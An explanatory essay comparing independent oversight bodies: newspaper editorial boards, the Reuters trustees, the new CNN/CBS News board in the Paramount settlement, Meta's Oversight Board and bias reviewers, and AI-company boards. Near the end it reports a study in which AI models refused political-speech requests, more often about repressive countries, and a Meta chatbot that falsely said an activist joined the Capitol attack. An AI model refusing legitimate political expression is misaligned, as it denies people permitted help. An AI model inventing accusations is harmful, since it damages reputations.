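An ombudsman who reports to a company's executives cannot easily investigate them. Some news organisations have had boards to stop the owner from dictating coverage or removing an inconvenient editor. These boards are often created during a takeover, when a government or a seller can still demand concessions from the buyer. The newest board will oversee CNN and CBS News. Twelve states secured it in September 2026, when they settled a lawsuit against Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, CNN's parent company.

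Rupert Murdoch agreed to two of the best-known older boards, at The Times of London and The Wall Street Journal. Both boards could veto an editor's dismissal, but an editor soon left each paper.

### Murdoch's two boards

Murdoch bought The Times and The Sunday Times in 1981, when he already owned two of Britain's biggest newspapers. The British government approved the purchase without the usual monopolies inquiry but set legally binding conditions. Editors would decide what their papers published and whom to hire, within an agreed budget. Murdoch could not appoint or dismiss an editor unless a group of independent directors approved.

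Harold Evans became editor of The Times that year and lasted about 12 months. In March 1982 Murdoch asked him to resign, and he did so after holding out for several days. The independent directors could have vetoed a dismissal but not a resignation, and they approved his successor. In his memoir, *Good Times, Bad Times*, Evans described pressure that built up day by day, which outside directors could hardly control. He complained, for example, that Murdoch never gave him a proper budget. An editor without one has to ask the owner about almost any large expense, so the promise of freedom within a budget gave Evans little independence.

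The directors were more assertive 30 years later. In December 2012 James Harding, the editor of The Times, told his staff that Murdoch's company wanted someone else and that he had agreed to stand down. The company chose John Witherow, the editor of The Sunday Times, to replace him. The directors did not confirm Witherow at first because they feared that the company meant to merge the two papers, which the 1981 conditions forbade. He was acting editor until they approved him in September 2013. This was probably the closest the directors came to using their veto, but it did not keep Harding in his job. The British government released the company from the conditions in 2022.

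Murdoch's News Corporation bought Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, in 2007. The Bancroft family, which controlled Dow Jones, wanted protection for its journalists before selling, so this time the safeguard was a contract with the seller rather than a government condition. A special committee of five outsiders would have to approve the appointment or dismissal of the Journal's managing editor, who ran its news coverage, and of two other senior editors. The committee could also publish its views in the Journal.

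Marcus Brauchli, the managing editor, resigned in April 2008, four months after the sale closed. He told his staff he had come to believe that the new owners should choose their own managing editor. The committee learned of the resignation only when it was nearly settled. It complained publicly that the company should have told it sooner and asked for a bigger role in choosing his successor, but it did not try to reverse the resignation. A few weeks later it approved Robert Thomson, a former editor of The Times whom Murdoch had already made the Journal's publisher.

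A veto over dismissals protects only an editor who refuses to leave. Few editors will stay to fight an owner who controls their budget and can offer them a generous payment to leave quietly. The veto may still have had some value, because it made a sudden sacking harder and could have kept out an obviously unsuitable successor. Murdoch may also have left some editors alone because he expected a board to object, though nobody can count those occasions. But neither board saved an editor he is known to have wanted to replace.

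### The Reuters trustees

The trustees of the news agency Reuters have a different kind of veto, over who may control the company. When Reuters first sold shares to the public in 1984, it created a single "founders share" and gave it to a separate company that the trustees run. If someone tries to take control of Reuters without the trustees' consent, that share can outvote all the others combined. The trustees are supposed to use it to uphold principles dating from 1941, which require Reuters to stay free of bias and out of the hands of any single interest or faction.

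The trustees appear never to have used the share to defeat a bid. Their hardest decision came in 2007, when Thomson, a Canadian information company, offered to buy Reuters. The Thomson family would own more than half of the merged company, although the rules normally limited any shareholder to 15%. The trustees made an exception, and Thomson agreed that the whole merged company would adopt the Reuters principles and keep the founders share.

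Thomson had to satisfy the trustees before the sale, while they could still stop it, whereas the Dow Jones committee learned about Brauchli too late to do much. Still, a critic could fairly say that the trustees waived their main rule the one time it mattered. An unwelcome bidder can't get around the founders share by persuading somebody to resign, but the share does little to help a reporter whose story an executive wants to drop.

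### How the CNN board came about

The Justice Department cleared Paramount's takeover of Warner on June 12, 2026, on the grounds that streaming had given conventional Hollywood studios more competitors, Michigan Public (2026) reported. A month later, twelve states sued under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition.

The states' case was about films and cable television, and they did not allege that the merger would reduce competition in news. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Files Lawsuit to Block $110 Billion Warner Bros./Paramount Merger* (2026), the merged company would have about 27% of the market for wide-release films, more than 30% of the market for expected blockbusters, and 27% of the market for licensing basic cable channels.

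A week after the states sued, a judge temporarily stopped the companies from closing the deal. Paramount then agreed to wait until June 2027 or a court ruling, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Deal Halting Warner Bros./ Paramount Merger*. But from October 1, each day of delay would cost Paramount $7 million.

People at both companies had suggested an editorial board before the states settled. Mark Thompson, who runs CNN, had proposed one modeled on the Scott Trust, which owns The Guardian, according to Semafor's *CNN president pitches giving network an editorial board*. In August 2026 Ari Emanuel, a business partner of Paramount's chief executive, David Ellison, raised the idea on television. According to *Ellison's CNN Board Game* (Darcy, 2026), Emanuel thought a board might calm people who worried about Ellison's father, Larry, controlling both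 CNN and CBS. Within days The Wall Street Journal reported that Paramount's executives had discussed using a board to ease concerns about the takeover, according to The Desk's *Paramount weighs independent board over CBS News, CNN concerns* (2026). Paramount said only that it was open to "internal improvements to journalistic integrity".

Connecticut, New York, Massachusetts and Minnesota wanted much more than a board and pressed Paramount to sell CNN. William Tong, Connecticut's attorney general, held out until late on Sunday, September 20, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Done and Dusted* (2026). Rob Bonta, the California attorney general who led the coalition, announced the settlement the next morning. A federal judge approved it on September 30 (Manfredi, *Rob Bonta, Makan Delrahim Get Candid on Paramount Settlement*, 2026), hours before the daily payments were due to begin.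 The merger closed on October 6. Experts quoted in Law360's *Paramount, State AGs Chose Certainty Over Merger Trial Risk* attributed the settlement to politics and to the risk that either side could lose in court.

### What the decree requires

The merged company, now called Skydance, must set up a "News Editorial Independence Board" within 180 days of the closing, or by early April 2027. *CNN now has a new owner* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the board's terms from court documents. The board will have five members, all "active or retired" journalists with at least ten years' experience. Skydance's directors appoint them for three years, receive their reports and can remove them for cause. No more than two members may belong to the same political party. Government employees cannot serve on the board or oversee who does. Skydance does not appear to have named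 any members by early December.

The board has three duties:

- to write "guiding editorial principles" based on the two networks' existing standards
- to resolve "any disputes" between the networks' employees and corporate management
- to monitor "adherence to ethical journalism" in the networks' coverage of the United States.

The states' other terms carry more obvious penalties. Paramount promised to release at least 30 films a year, rising to 32, and will owe $30 million for each film it falls short, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. It also promised to negotiate with cable companies separately over Paramount's channels and Warner's, so that it can't force them to buy both.

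The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Consent Decree* (2026) provides for a compliance monitor, a separate monitoring trustee and a committee of up to five attorneys general's offices. If the trustee and the committee believe that Skydance has seriously broken the cable terms, they notify the judge. Skydance then has six months to fix the breach. If it fails and the judge finds against it, it must sell a group of channels that includes BET and Comedy Central. The television writer Ellis (2026), in *What I Got Right (And Wrong) About The Paramount Settlement Terms*, doubts that the sale would hurt Skydance much, because several of the channels have not made new programmes for years.

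A trustee can't measure editorial independence the way they can count films or read cable contracts. A company that disobeys a consent decree risks being held in contempt of court, so the states could probably force Skydance to appoint five qualified people on time. They would have much more trouble if Skydance appointed a timid board, because a judge couldn't punish the company for the board's verdict on a story without first deciding what the right verdict was.

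The film and cable commitments last until December 31, 2031. If the board lasts as long, Skydance's directors will appoint its members at least twice, because terms that start in spring 2027 end in 2030. Members who hope to be reappointed will have some reason to avoid offending the directors.

### What the board could settle

Katz reported that sovereign wealth funds tied to Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Abu Dhabi agreed to put $24 billion into the merger in return for 38.5% of the merged company's non-voting shares. If a CNN reporter were investigating the Saudi fund and a Skydance executive told CNN to drop the story, the reporter could take the dispute to the board. This would be better than complaining to the CBS ombudsman, who can only pass complaints to executives, because the board is supposed to resolve the dispute itself and its members will know how a newsroom works.

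They will then report to Skydance's directors, chaired by David Ellison. If Ellison gave the order, the board would be telling him he was wrong and would need his company's cooperation to get the story broadcast.

If CNN's own editor drops the story instead, the reporter might have no case, because the board is meant to settle disputes with corporate management, and an editor-in-chief may not count as corporate management. This could be a serious gap, since an owner who has chosen a sympathetic editor seldom needs to give orders. The worst disputes at CBS News have been about Bari Weiss, whom Ellison put in charge of the newsroom.

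The boards at The Times and Dow Jones could at least vote on the choice of editor. Grantham-Philips does not list approving or protecting editors among the Skydance board's duties. Thompson is staying at CNN, separately from Weiss at CBS, and told his staff he would keep his existing "responsibilities and prerogatives". Ellison could apparently replace him without asking the board first. Thompson might be able to bring his dismissal to the board as a dispute, but only after it was under way.

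An owner can also change a newsroom slowly. J. Christopher Hamilton, who teaches at Syracuse University, told the Associated Press that decisions about budgets and staff "can gradually affect the editorial character of a news organization". Evans had made much the same complaint about The Times. A board that waits for disputes is likely to miss this kind of influence, because a budget cut affects hundreds of stories without anyone having to mention a specific one.

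The table compares the four boards on the six questions.

| Question | Times independent directors, 1981–2022 | Dow Jones special committee, since 2007 | Reuters trustees, since 1984 | CNN and CBS News board, due by April 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The company, with the existing independent directors' approval | News Corporation and Dow Jones agreed on the first members | The trustees' own nominating committee | Skydance's directors, who can remove members for cause |
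| Who pays? | The company | The company | The company | Presumably Skydance |
| What can it see? | Board papers, and disputes that editors raised | Mainly what editors and the company bring to it | Share ownership, and the company's reports to the trustees | Disputes with management, and US coverage |
| What can it compel? | It could block the hiring or firing of an editor | It can block the hiring or firing of three senior editors | It can outvote a bidder for control | It resolves disputes, but has no reported veto over editors |
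| What may it publish? | It seldom said anything in public | Its views, in the Journal | Statements on the Reuters principles | It reports to the directors |
| What follows if the company ignores it? | The government could enforce the conditions | Bad publicity, and perhaps a claim for breach of contract | The founders share decides the vote | The states could go to court, but probably not over a particular story |

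### Too weak or too intrusive?

Bonta said the board would help "ensure independent, objective, fact-based reporting" at both networks. Megan Duncan, a journalism scholar at Virginia Tech, expects it to be less effective because the company will choose its members. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which campaigns for journalists' rights, called it "worthless" for the same reason. The party limit doesn't solve this problem, since the directors could appoint two members of one party and three unaffiliated people who share their views.

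The foundation also thinks the board threatens press freedom. It asks how attorneys general or judges could hold Paramount responsible for what the board does without interfering in the news themselves. It warns that attorneys general with opposite politics may inherit the power to enforce the decree. Colorado and Washington accepted the rest of the settlement but declined to sign the board's terms.

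This danger depends on what a state tries to enforce. Asking a judge to make Skydance fill an empty board seat would hardly affect news coverage, but asking for action because the board had failed to monitor "ethical journalism" would come close to having a state official judge CNN's reporting. Bonta's own description of the board, which refers to objective and fact-based reporting, makes it sound more like a check on the networks' journalists than on their owner.

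The states tried to reduce the risk by keeping government employees away from the appointments. But that left Skydance's directors to choose the members alone, and no official could reject a bad choice the way the FTC can reject an assessor. The states could have asked for an independent body to pick the first five members and let those members choose their successors, roughly as the Reuters trustees do. The board would then have been independent of Ellison, and no official would have had a say in who sits on it.

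Reason criticizes the settlement on other grounds. The magazine argues that the states coerced Paramount by threatening a long court fight when the daily fee was about to start, and that Bonta really wanted to keep the Ellisons from controlling both networks. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the result, because the Ellisons now control both. But the magazine has a point about the method, since the states sued over films and cable channels and obtained a board for newsrooms. Courts can approve a consent decree that goes further than any order they could have made after a trial, but its terms must fall within the general scope of the case, and a news board is far removed from the markets in the states' complaint.

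The states' pressure resembles the FCC's over the CBS ombudsman. The main difference is that the states had to allege a violation of law and put their case to a judge, while the FCC could just delay. Paramount had been considering a board for at least five weeks before it settled, so the charge of coercion is probably stronger for the film quotas than for the board.

Reason adds that CBS News has shown no sign of giving in to the government under its new owner. In October 2025 it refused, like many other news organisations, to accept the Pentagon's restrictions on reporters. In September 2026, after Trump barred CNN, Politico and MS NOW from the White House, CBS joined other networks in criticising the ban and declined to cover presidential events until he lifted it. This is good evidence that CBS will defy Trump in public alongside its competitors, but weaker evidence of how it will handle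 individual stories, where it acts alone. It also does not rebut the *60 Minutes* journalists who complained of bias and lost their jobs.

Ellison has said repeatedly that he will protect both newsrooms. In March he told CNBC that editorial independence "will absolutely be maintained" at CNN, as he said it had been at CBS. Thompson told his staff he had "real confidence" that Skydance's leaders would support independent news. He knows CNN far better than outside critics do, but he also works for Ellison. The Freedom of the Press Foundation is less trusting, and in *Paramount’s sham editorial ‘independence’ board* it cites a Wall Street Journal report that David and Larry Ellison promised to overhaul CNN during negotiations with Trump.

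Tong told the Columbia Journalism Review that he had wanted CNN "untethered from the mother ship", and pointed to Versant, the separate company that Comcast created for MSNBC, now MS NOW. He also expects the merged company to cut newsroom jobs to help pay down its $78 billion of debt. Jeffrey Kessler, a lawyer for Paramount, replied that the merger would leave CNN "healthier". Neither prediction can be tested yet. Hollywood's writers got a firmer promise on job cuts than the states did, and their union will know at once if Paramount breaks it. The Writers Guild of America said that, in a separate settlement, the company agreed not to lay off any writers at CBS News Broadcast for five years.

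Selling CNN would have dealt with Ellison's influence there more directly than any board, and no official would have had to judge the network's reporting afterwards. It would not have helped CBS News, which, according to Grantham-Philips, Tong also wanted Paramount to give up. CNN would also have faced risks as a separate company, because cable channels are losing subscribers and its new shareholders could later have sold it. The Guardian avoids the risk of such a sale because the Scott Trust owns it. Thompson suggested a similar body for CNN, but it would have given the network the same protection only if Paramount had also handed over ownership.

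## Meta's Oversight Board and outside bias reviewers

Skydance will have much more control over the CNN board than Meta has over its Oversight Board, which reviews what Facebook and Instagram take down or leave up. The Oversight Board gets its money through a trust, publishes its rulings and can overrule Meta on individual posts. It began taking cases in October 2020. Its founders hoped that other social media companies would copy the idea or join in, but none had done so when the board reviewed its first five years in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*.

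Facebook announced the idea for the Oversight Board in 2018, the year of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. It also faced anger for failing to remove hate speech during the killing of Rohingya people in Myanmar. Mark Zuckerberg said the company shouldn't make so many important decisions about speech and safety on its own, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*.

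### The trust and the members

In October 2019 Facebook set up a trust in Delaware, which owns a company that hires the Oversight Board's staff and pays its members. Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019), the founding agreement, bars Meta from taking back money it has contributed. But Meta has no general duty to contribute more, and nobody can amend the agreement without its consent. Meta could therefore stop contributing and leave the board with only the money it already has.

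The Oversight Board announced in *Securing Ongoing Funding for the Oversight Board* that Meta had contributed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists a further $30 million, meant to keep it running through 2027. These contributions total $310 million, but the actual figure may be higher. Reuters' *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) puts Meta's commitment at $35 million or more a year, and Tolomia's *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (2026) cites at least $30 million a year for three years.

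Meta picked the first co-chairs and helped them choose the other original members. Since then, under the charter published by the Oversight Board (2023), a committee of members has found new ones, and the trustees formally appoint them. Anyone, including Meta, can suggest candidates. Members serve up to three terms of three years each, and the trustees can remove them for breaking the code of conduct but not for their rulings. The board had 21 members at the end of 2025.

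Meta still selects the trustees. They are not allowed to interfere in cases, but they approve the budget with the co-chairs and ask Meta for more money when funds run low.

### From appeal to ruling

Suppose Instagram removes a student's video of a protest in Nairobi. She first has to appeal to Meta. If she loses, she has 15 days to apply to the Oversight Board under its bylaws (2025). A committee of members then has up to 90 days to decide whether to take her case. If it does, a panel of five members, at least one from the region, reads her statement and Meta's explanation of the removal.

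The panel can ask Meta for more information. Meta can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary, technically unfeasible, or ruled out by law or by privacy or safety concerns. After the panel drafts its ruling, every board member can comment, and a majority of the board can send the case to a new panel.

The board aims to publish its ruling within 90 days of announcing a case, and Meta has seven days to restore the video if she wins. The whole process can take about six months, long after most protests have ended. A faster route takes 30 days at most, but the co-chairs can use it only if Meta asks for it or agrees.

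The board's ruling on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out might break the law. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it decides whether acting on them is feasible. Everything else the board issues is advisory, so if it recommends changing the rule applied to the student's video, Meta must reply publicly within 60 days but can refuse.

"Binding" here means Meta has promised to comply. No statute requires it to, and breaking the promise would bring no automatic penalty, though the FTC might be able to treat it as deception. The board says Meta has kept its promise.

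The board has no authority over some of Meta's largest services. It cannot review messages on WhatsApp, Messenger or Instagram, or listings on Facebook Marketplace. Its charter also gives it no power over how Meta's software ranks posts or which products Meta launches.

### What the board has produced

People sent the board 558,227 appeals in 2024, and Meta referred eight cases. The total was a third higher than in 2023. The board issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. A decision can cover several appeals, but nearly everyone who appeals gets no ruling. In 2026, the board's case numbers had reached at least 47 when it ruled on two graphic videos from Iran, according to its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*.

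In 2021, its first year of rulings, the board overturned Meta in 14 of 20 cases. The board picks cases that are difficult or likely to set a precedent, so this share doesn't measure how often Meta gets things wrong. Of the board's 65 decisions in 2024, 31 were summary decisions, which are short rulings on cases in which Meta has already admitted its mistake and reversed itself. Most users who reach the board have already been through Meta's own appeals process, so that process presumably missed errors that Meta recognised once the board was involved.

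Appeals Centre Europe, a newer body in Dublin, handles far more disputes than the Oversight Board. The Board's trust paid to set it up under a European law that lets users take complaints about large platforms to certified outside bodies. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, over half of them eligible. Where its reviewers could see the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. But their decisions aren't binding, and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that by August 2025 Meta had carried out about half of those it had responded to.

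Since only a tiny share of users get a ruling, the board affects most people through its recommendations. It had made 317 by August 2025, and its annual report sorts nearly all of them by what Meta had done in response.

| Status in August 2025 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Carried out, with published evidence | 60 |
| Partly carried out, with published evidence | 47 |
| In progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this or already did it, without published evidence | 47 |
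| Declined | 46 |
| Left out or reworded by Meta | 26 |

The board's report on its first five years overstates Meta's record when it says the company "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations. The annual report gives almost the same percentage, but counts work in progress and things Meta says it was already doing. By the strictest standard, Meta had fully carried out 19%, or 34% if partial cases are included. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* uses the loosest measure, saying that the company has committed to implementing 80% of 326 recommendations or to exploring whether it could.

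Some of these changes affected many people. Meta began labelling AI-generated images and videos in May 2024 after the board recommended it, and over 29 days that October, Facebook users viewed more than 360 million labelled items. The board also examined cross-check, a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removed them. Some harmful posts had stayed up for weeks while awaiting this review. After the board's advice, Meta reported that it was resolving 90% of these reviews in a small fraction of the time. However, the public had learned about cross-check from a whistleblower, and the board complained in 2021 that Facebook had not been fully open with it about the programme.

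The board's advice on elections shows the problem with counting recommendations at all. After Brazil's 2022 election, it urged Meta to develop a way to measure its efforts to protect elections and to publish the results. Meta said in June 2025 that it had done this, with a framework of eight "pillars". But in October 2026 the board's co-chairs complained that Meta still had no public measures of how well its enforcement worked (Oversight Board, 2026).

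The Oversight Board was responding to two errors. Meta had removed an Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement against President Trump, shortly before the midterm elections. It had also restricted advertising accounts belonging to Brazil's president, who was running for re-election. Combs (2026) reported in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical glitches. Without the figures the board wanted, outsiders can't tell whether such glitches are rare or whether they affect some political groups more than others.

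### The ruling on Donald Trump

Facebook suspended Trump indefinitely on January 7, 2021, the day after his supporters attacked the Capitol, and referred its decision to the board two weeks later. On May 5 the board ruled that the suspension was justified but that Facebook was wrong to make it indefinite, because the company's rules contained no such penalty. It accused Facebook of trying to "avoid its responsibilities" by passing the problem to the board, and gave the company six months to choose a penalty that fitted its rules.

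In June Facebook set the suspension at two years and published a scale of penalties for public figures during unrest. It let Trump return in early 2023. The ruling forced Facebook to give reasons and a time limit for the first time, but the company chose the limit.

The board had less success when it asked about Facebook's own role. It asked the company 46 questions, of which Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. Some of the unanswered questions were about whether the design of the news feed had made Trump's posts more visible. The board also recommended a thorough review of how Facebook's design and policies might have contributed to the false story of a stolen election and to the violence. Facebook did not commission the review and pointed instead to academic research it was already supporting.

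A less contentious recommendation from the Trump case led to a lasting change. In August 2022, Meta adopted a protocol for handling posts during crises, which gives moderators extra tools when an event meets set criteria.

In January 2025 Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension. The board had found the suspension justified, but its ruling did not protect the company from political pressure after Trump won back the presidency.

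### The end of US fact-checking

On January 7, 2025, four years after the suspension, Meta announced that it would stop paying outside organisations to check facts on its platforms in the United States. It would instead use Community Notes, which are short corrections that users write and rate. It also loosened its rules on hate speech about immigrants and LGBTQ people, and stopped looking for many kinds of rule-breaking unless a user complained.

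Meta did not ask the board to review any of this first, and the charter did not require it to. The board initially welcomed a new approach to fact-checking. By April, however, it was criticizing Meta for acting "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and urging the company to assess whether the new policies might do harm, Reuters reported.

The board also asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from its hate speech rules, which the company had rewritten without consulting the board. Meta replied that it was still "assessing feasibility", according to Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'*. It would not commit to three other recommendations in the same case, including one to examine how its new policies might affect the rights of LGBTQ users.

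Meta later asked the board, in the second half of 2025, what it should consider when introducing Community Notes outside the United States, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, a summary published by Meta (Turner, 2026). In September 2026, when Meta was planning a trial in 16 Latin American countries, the board saw advantages for free expression but warned of risks, the German site FinanzNachrichten (2026) reported. So the board could advise on extending the policy, but Meta had already adopted it at home.

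### Less money and a search for new work

In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told board members it might stop funding the board after 2028. Meta had already cut funding significantly for 2026 and signalled more cuts over the following two years. Staff were expecting layoffs, and Meta was sending the board fewer cases and policy questions. One option was for the board's trust to create a new organisation that would work for other platforms.

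Eight weeks later, Meta added money to the trust. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza, a co-chair of the board, announced that the money would keep the board running through 2028, but did not say how much Meta had paid or what would happen after that. The new funding is consistent with Platformer's story, which was mainly about the years after 2028.

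Platformer linked the cuts to Meta's spending on AI and its shift from human moderators to automated systems. The board can't be much of a financial burden, since $30 million is less than two hours of Meta's 2024 revenue. If Meta does close the board, it will more likely be because executives no longer think it is useful.

The board now also reviews permanent account bans. In June 2026 it issued its first ruling on one, involving an account that Meta had disabled for targeting public figures. It called for clearer information and a fair appeals process, according to MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026). People who lose an account can lose years of photographs and contacts, so these rulings matter more to many of them than a decision about one post.

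The Oversight Board also wants to advise AI companies. In July 2026 it published its first study of AI models, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech*. Researchers asked ten models from companies including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write material such as protest flyers and critical poems about governments around the world. On average the models refused 14% of requests about countries with strong protections for speech and 34% of requests about repressive ones, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*.

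The models often cited local laws when they refused, even though the researchers were in Australia, where those laws don't apply. A person who has fled a repressive country might therefore be unable to get help criticising its government. Carozza called this "censorship by proxy". The study doesn't show that any government asked for the refusals, which could also result from a model's training data or a company's general caution.

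Meta pays for the board, and the researchers tested one of its models, but Meta had no part in the study. The board has no formal way to make any AI company respond, and no other company has publicly shown interest in working with it, as Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* pointed out. The charter covers only Meta's services, and the board cannot change it without Meta's agreement. Tolomia reported in May that Meta had not acted on the changes the board would need. Some AI developers have set up their own boards instead.

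### Reasoned rulings on a narrow subject

Defenders of the board point out that before it existed, Facebook executives settled hard cases in private and often told users little about which rule they had broken. The board now publishes reasoned rulings based on international human rights law and informed by more than 11,000 comments from outsiders. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues note in *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* that 95% of Facebook's users live outside the United States. Many of them have no trustworthy regulator at home, such as dissidents in Cambodia, who would hardly want their government to decide what Facebook removes.

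The co-chairs who wrote that article have an obvious interest in the answer, but their argument is sound. The First Amendment would also prevent a US agency from doing most of what the board does. The board can explain its findings publicly, whereas the assessor who checks Meta's privacy programme for the FTC reports in confidence.

The objection that Meta funds the board is the weakest of critics' three main objections. Meta cannot punish a ruling by taking back money it has already paid, and the co-chairs issued their sharp statement on elections less than five months after Meta added to the board's funding. There is no public evidence that the board has softened a decision to please Meta. The board's dependence matters more when it asks for wider powers, because it then needs Meta's consent as well as its money.

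The objections that the board has narrow jurisdiction and no power over design or business decisions are much harder to answer. Restoring a protest video costs Meta almost nothing, but changing how the news feed promotes angry posts might cost it a good deal, and Facebook declined to answer the board's questions about this in 2021. The board admits that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". It can recommend design changes, and Meta has made some, such as letting users explain the context of a deleted post when they appeal. But Meta decides which of its choices the board may overrule, and it has excluded the most valuable ones.

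### Three reviewers of bias

Facebook had also tried appointing individuals to answer critics who thought it was biased. In May 2018 it announced two reviews. Laura Murphy, a former head of the American Civil Liberties Union's Washington office, would examine its effect on civil rights, and Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator, would look into conservatives' complaints that it suppressed their views.

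Murphy worked for two years with a civil rights law firm and published three reports. Her team consulted about a hundred civil rights organisations and had access to Facebook's staff and policies, though it depended on the company for internal information. During the audit, Facebook banned praise of white nationalism and strengthened its rules against misleading people about how to vote. It also restricted ad targeting for housing, jobs and credit, but it did so to settle lawsuits, so the audit was only partly responsible.

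Her final report, in July 2020, sharply criticized Facebook for leaving up posts in which Trump made misleading claims about postal voting and wrote that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". The auditors called such decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights" and thought the company had not sought enough expert advice before making them. Facebook agreed to hire a senior executive for civil rights but did not accept every recommendation. Murphy could embarrass the company publicly, which is more than most company-paid reviewers can do, but she couldn't reverse its decisions.

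Kyl and his law firm, Covington & Burling, interviewed 133 conservative politicians, organisations and users. Their eight-page interim report of August 2019 sorted the complaints into categories and listed steps Facebook had taken in response. For example, Facebook had relaxed a ban on advertisements showing medical tubes attached to the body, which had blocked anti-abortion groups' pictures of premature babies.

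Kyl's team did not test whether Facebook treated conservatives worse than other people. That would have required a large sample of similar posts from left and right, with a record of what moderators did to each. Interviews can show what people believe and uncover a bad rule, as they did with the medical tubes, but they can't establish a pattern of unequal treatment. Liberals said that Kyl had found no evidence of bias, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, dismissed the exercise as a smokescreen. Facebook does not appear to have published a final version of the report.

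The third reviewer is Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. He sued Meta for defamation in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely said he took part in the attack on the Capitol. They settled in August, and Meta agreed to make him an adviser on political bias in its AI. In a joint statement, they said Meta had made great progress on accuracy and bias since it began talking to him, but they gave no measurements.

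A false accusation of rioting can ruin someone's reputation, so Meta had good reason to correct its chatbot and compensate Starbuck, but his grievance didn't make him a neutral judge of political bias. Murphy and Kyl had political backgrounds too, but outsiders could read what they wrote. Starbuck does not appear to have published any findings for Meta, and the company has not disclosed what information he can see.

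| Question | Oversight Board, since 2020 | Murphy, 2018–2020 | Kyl, 2018–2019 | Starbuck, since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | Trustees selected by Meta, from the board's own candidates | Facebook | Facebook | Meta, in a settlement |
| Who pays? | Meta, through a trust | Facebook | Presumably Facebook | Terms not public |
| What can it see? | Case files, and other information that Meta agrees to give | Staff, policies and information from Facebook | Interviews, and Facebook's explanations | Not disclosed |
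| What can it compel? | The removal or return of a post | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, as far as is known |
| What may it publish? | Rulings, advice and research | Three public reports | One interim report | Not disclosed |
| What follows if it is ignored? | A broken promise if Meta defies a ruling; bad publicity if it rejects advice | Bad publicity | Complaints from conservatives | Nothing that outsiders would see |

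The Oversight Board's AI study was a better test of political bias than Kyl's interviews, because the researchers put comparable requests to each model and counted the refusals. Meta could let Starbuck run a similar test on its chatbot and publish the results. Calvert (2026) reports in *Chilling Political Dissent* that the FTC asked in July 2026 for comments on a proposed policy about AI companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers. Calvert considers the FTC's concern speculative and the board's evidence real. But the FTC could demand Meta's internal records to check whether its concern is justified, which neither the board nor Starbuck can do.

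## Safety boards and trusts at AI companies

Two leading AI developers have created bodies with more power, at least formally, than Meta's Oversight Board, which has no say over which products Meta launches. OpenAI has a safety committee that can delay the release of a new model, and Anthropic has a trust that elects most of the company's directors.

No federal law requires either company to have such a body. But OpenAI has promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that it will keep its committee, which makes the committee harder to drop than a panel of advisers.

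### Google's council and Axon's board

Google announced an external council on the ethics of AI on March 26, 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year and advise on subjects such as facial recognition, but they could not block anything. More than 2,000 Google employees soon signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. She was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before it had met.

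Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had more success at first with the AI ethics board of outside experts it set up in 2018. The next year the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon accepted the advice. In 2022 the board spent months considering a trial of police drones armed with Tasers and voted eight to four against it.

A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. Board members had pleaded with Axon to hold back. Nine of the 12 resigned and publicly explained why, and Axon paused the project. Smith had been free to ignore the board's vote, but the resignations, a protest that members can make only once, embarrassed him enough to change his plans.

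### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. It set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to attract investors, but left the charity's board in control. The board's duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, and it could dismiss the chief executive even if investors objected.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving no examples. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

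The conflict between OpenAI's old board and Altman was only partly a fight between safety and profit. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for OpenAI's new board, concluded in 2024 that the old directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety. Helen Toner, one of those directors, has said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. In 2026 a jury rejected Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, but former directors testified during the trial that Altman had misled them.

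The directors had an undisputed legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep him out. Most of OpenAI's value lay in its staff, who could leave. The directors had also explained their decision so poorly that employees had little reason to support it.

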